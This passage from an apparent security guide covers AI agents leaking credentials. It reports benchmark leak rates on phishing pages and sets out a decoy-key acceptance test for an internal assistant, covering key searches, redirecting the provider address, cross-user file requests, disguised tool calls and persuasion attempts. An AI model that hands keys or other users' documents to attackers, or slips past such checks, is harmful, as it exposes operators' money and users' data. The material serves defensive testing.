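| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked the most in the directed setting, at 76.7%.

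Opus 4.8 leaked far less in the autonomous setting mainly because it rarely signed in anywhere. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on phishing and legitimate pages, fell from 81.1% to 54.9%, close to the 50% that an agent would score by never submitting anything. In some of the cases counted as "false refusals", leaving a genuine message for the user to deal with could be sensible, because the user had not asked the agent to sign in.

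The models' leak rates also varied widely with the type of warning sign. In the directed setting, Opus 4.8 leaked the key in 9.4% of cases when the domain was misspelled, but in 90.6% when the domain was correct and the connection was unencrypted. Doing well on a test of one kind of deception is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist another.

When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the official domains and told it to compare them before signing in, its directed leak rate in phishing cases fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its false refusals fell from 25.0% to 1.6%. It still leaked in some cases because the instruction left the decision to the model.

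These rates do not predict how often an agent would reveal its provider key to a caller. In CredLeakBench, an agent working for an honest user has to send a credential to the right place despite a hostile website. A caller who asks for a provider key is the attacker, and no reply should ever contain the key. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) comes closer to this case by testing whether untrusted text can affect a response that contains a secret, but it used two very small models.

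### An acceptance test for the assistant

The operators of the 200-employee assistant should build a copy of the deployment with the same scripts and settings, and put a decoy key where the real provider key would go, which is on the gateway in the recommended design. The decoy has to be a working key, unlike one used only as an alarm, because some of the tests need a successful model call. It should come from a spare project that has no uploaded files, can use only one cheap model and has a hard spending limit of a few dollars, so that losing the key would do little harm.

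They also need two test employees, A and B, and a document that only B may read and that contains a phrase found nowhere else. They should write down the expected results before they start, as Kenney and colleagues did, because a surprising result is easy to explain away afterwards.

| Test | What must succeed | What must fail | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access with sign-in switched off | A signs in normally and gets an answer | Any request without a session, and any new request while the sign-in service is down | A page that accepts a prompt, or a model call in the gateway's log |
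| Search of the agent's environment and logs | The search finds a harmless marker planted there | Finding the decoy key anywhere the agent's tools can read | The key, an encoded copy of it, or a usable cloud identity |
| Changed provider address | A model call to the normal address | Getting the key sent to a test server | The key in any part of a request that reaches the test server |
| Request for another user's file | B reads the document through the assistant | A's request for the same document | B's phrase in A's chat, or no refusal in the document store's log |
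| Spending limit reached | A call below the limit, and later a call from another project | Further calls after the limit and the provider's stated delay | Calls that continue, or an outage in another application |
| Timed revocation | A call just before revocation, and a call with the replacement key | Every call with the old key after the planned time | Any late success, even if earlier calls failed |

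Each test needs a call that must succeed, because a broken deployment can look secure. If the gateway is down, no key leaks and no spending limit fails, but that doesn't show that the keys are protected or that the limits work. Opus 4.8's autonomous result is a milder example, since its leak rate alone would make it look almost perfect. Each test also needs calls that must fail, because a deployment with no protection would pass any test that only checks whether calls succeed.

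#### Sign-in, files and the search for the key

The sign-in test should cover every address that accepts requests, including the agent's API, because a page can require sign-in while the API behind it does not. The operators should run the test from outside the company's network, in a browser with no saved session. They can then stop the sign-in service to see whether the check fails open, letting requests through without sign-in, as METR's did.

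A person, not the model, should search the environment for the key, using the same operating-system account and sandbox as the shell tool. If the operators ask the assistant to search and it refuses, they still don't know whether its tools can read the key. The search should cover environment variables, files, other processes, the secrets manager and the network address that issues the server's cloud identity.

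They should then use the assistant normally for a while, make every tool fail at least once, and search the conversation history, tool results, memory and logs for the key. Because they planted it, they can search for its exact text and usual encodings.

The search will probably find the agent's credential for the gateway, because the agent program needs access to it. The operators should confirm that this credential works only at the gateway and only within its budget. If a small team keeps its provider key in a secrets manager instead, the search may well find the key. The team should then assume that an attacker could spend everything the provider's limits allow.

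When user A asks for user B's file, the document store itself has to refuse the request. If the model declines and the store's log shows no refused request, the test hasn't checked the store's permissions. The operators can instead send the request directly from the document tool, using A's session and the document's identifier. They should also have B open the document before A asks for it, in case the assistant reuses B's search result.

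#### The provider address

The operators should try to change the address everywhere a caller might be able to, such as in a request, a project file or a shared prompt. They should use their own test server rather than a public service that echoes requests, because the owner of that service would receive the key if the test failed.

The operators should test more than one address, because a check can reject an obvious attack and accept a variation of it. Aljumaily and colleagues compared 33 ways to disguise a forbidden tool call. A simple check of the call's arguments accepted 18 of them, a more careful one accepted six, and a check tied to the user's task accepted one. The test addresses should include one that resembles the provider's and one that redirects to the test server.

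#### The spending limit and revocation

Operators can test the spending limit by setting it to $1 and sending calls, some at the same time, until the provider refuses them. They should record how far spending exceeded the limit and how long the provider took to react. These measurements give a better value for the delay $\delta$ in the loss formula than the provider's documentation does. They should also check, preferably at night, that the alert reached the person on duty.

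The revocation test comes last because it destroys the decoy key. One refused call does not prove that a key has stopped working. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) created and deleted a Google key in each of ten trials, then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

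At the spending rate in the Jet Night case, 23 minutes could cost up to $48,000. Leon found that a newer type of Gemini key stopped working after about a minute and a Google service account key after about five seconds. Google first declined to fix the delay for the older keys but reopened the report on 22 May 2026. It also scheduled the older keys to stop working for Gemini in September, so the one-minute delay is probably more relevant to an agent now.

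The assistant's operators can use the same method with any provider. They should start timing when the alarm goes off, not when someone deletes the key, because finding the right person and the right key may take longer than revoking it. They should also close a test employee's account and time how long the assistant keeps working for that employee.

#### Attempts to persuade the model

Once these tests pass, the operators can try to talk the assistant into revealing secrets or sending documents to strangers. This tests how well the model resists, which still matters for documents it has to read. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts in advance and reporting both the per-attempt and cumulative success rates. It also recommends checking that the attempts differ, because 300 nearly identical prompts provide much less evidence than 300 different ones.

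### Repeating the test and reading a pass

Operators should repeat the relevant tests after any change to the agent program, its tools, the model, the gateway, the sign-in system or the network rules. Temporary changes, such as LiteLLM's relaxed approval rule for releases, also require retesting. The tests of sign-in, key searches, provider addresses and file permissions take little enough effort to automate and run before every release.

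Running the full test every three months is sensible even if the operators have changed nothing, because providers make changes too. For example, Google keys for other services gained access to Gemini without any change to the keys themselves, and OpenAI has changed how its spending limits work. Kenney and colleagues also recommend testing what happens when a token expires, when an operator disables a connection and when an employee leaves.

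A pass applies only to the paths the operators tried, on the day they tried them. It does not rule out an unknown flaw in the gateway or a later malicious update. Even after a pass, an attacker may still be able to misuse the assistant by making model calls through the gateway or reaching documents the current employee is allowed to read.

A test with a decoy key can't show whether somebody has already copied the real one. If the real key was ever in the agent's environment, a prompt or a log, the operators should replace it before they deploy the tested design.

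The test can also miss keys stored outside the deployment. METR's stolen key was on a researcher's personal server, so testing METR's production platform would not have revealed the problem. Operators should therefore list all the active keys in the provider's console, find out where each one is stored and who uses it, and revoke any that nobody can account for.
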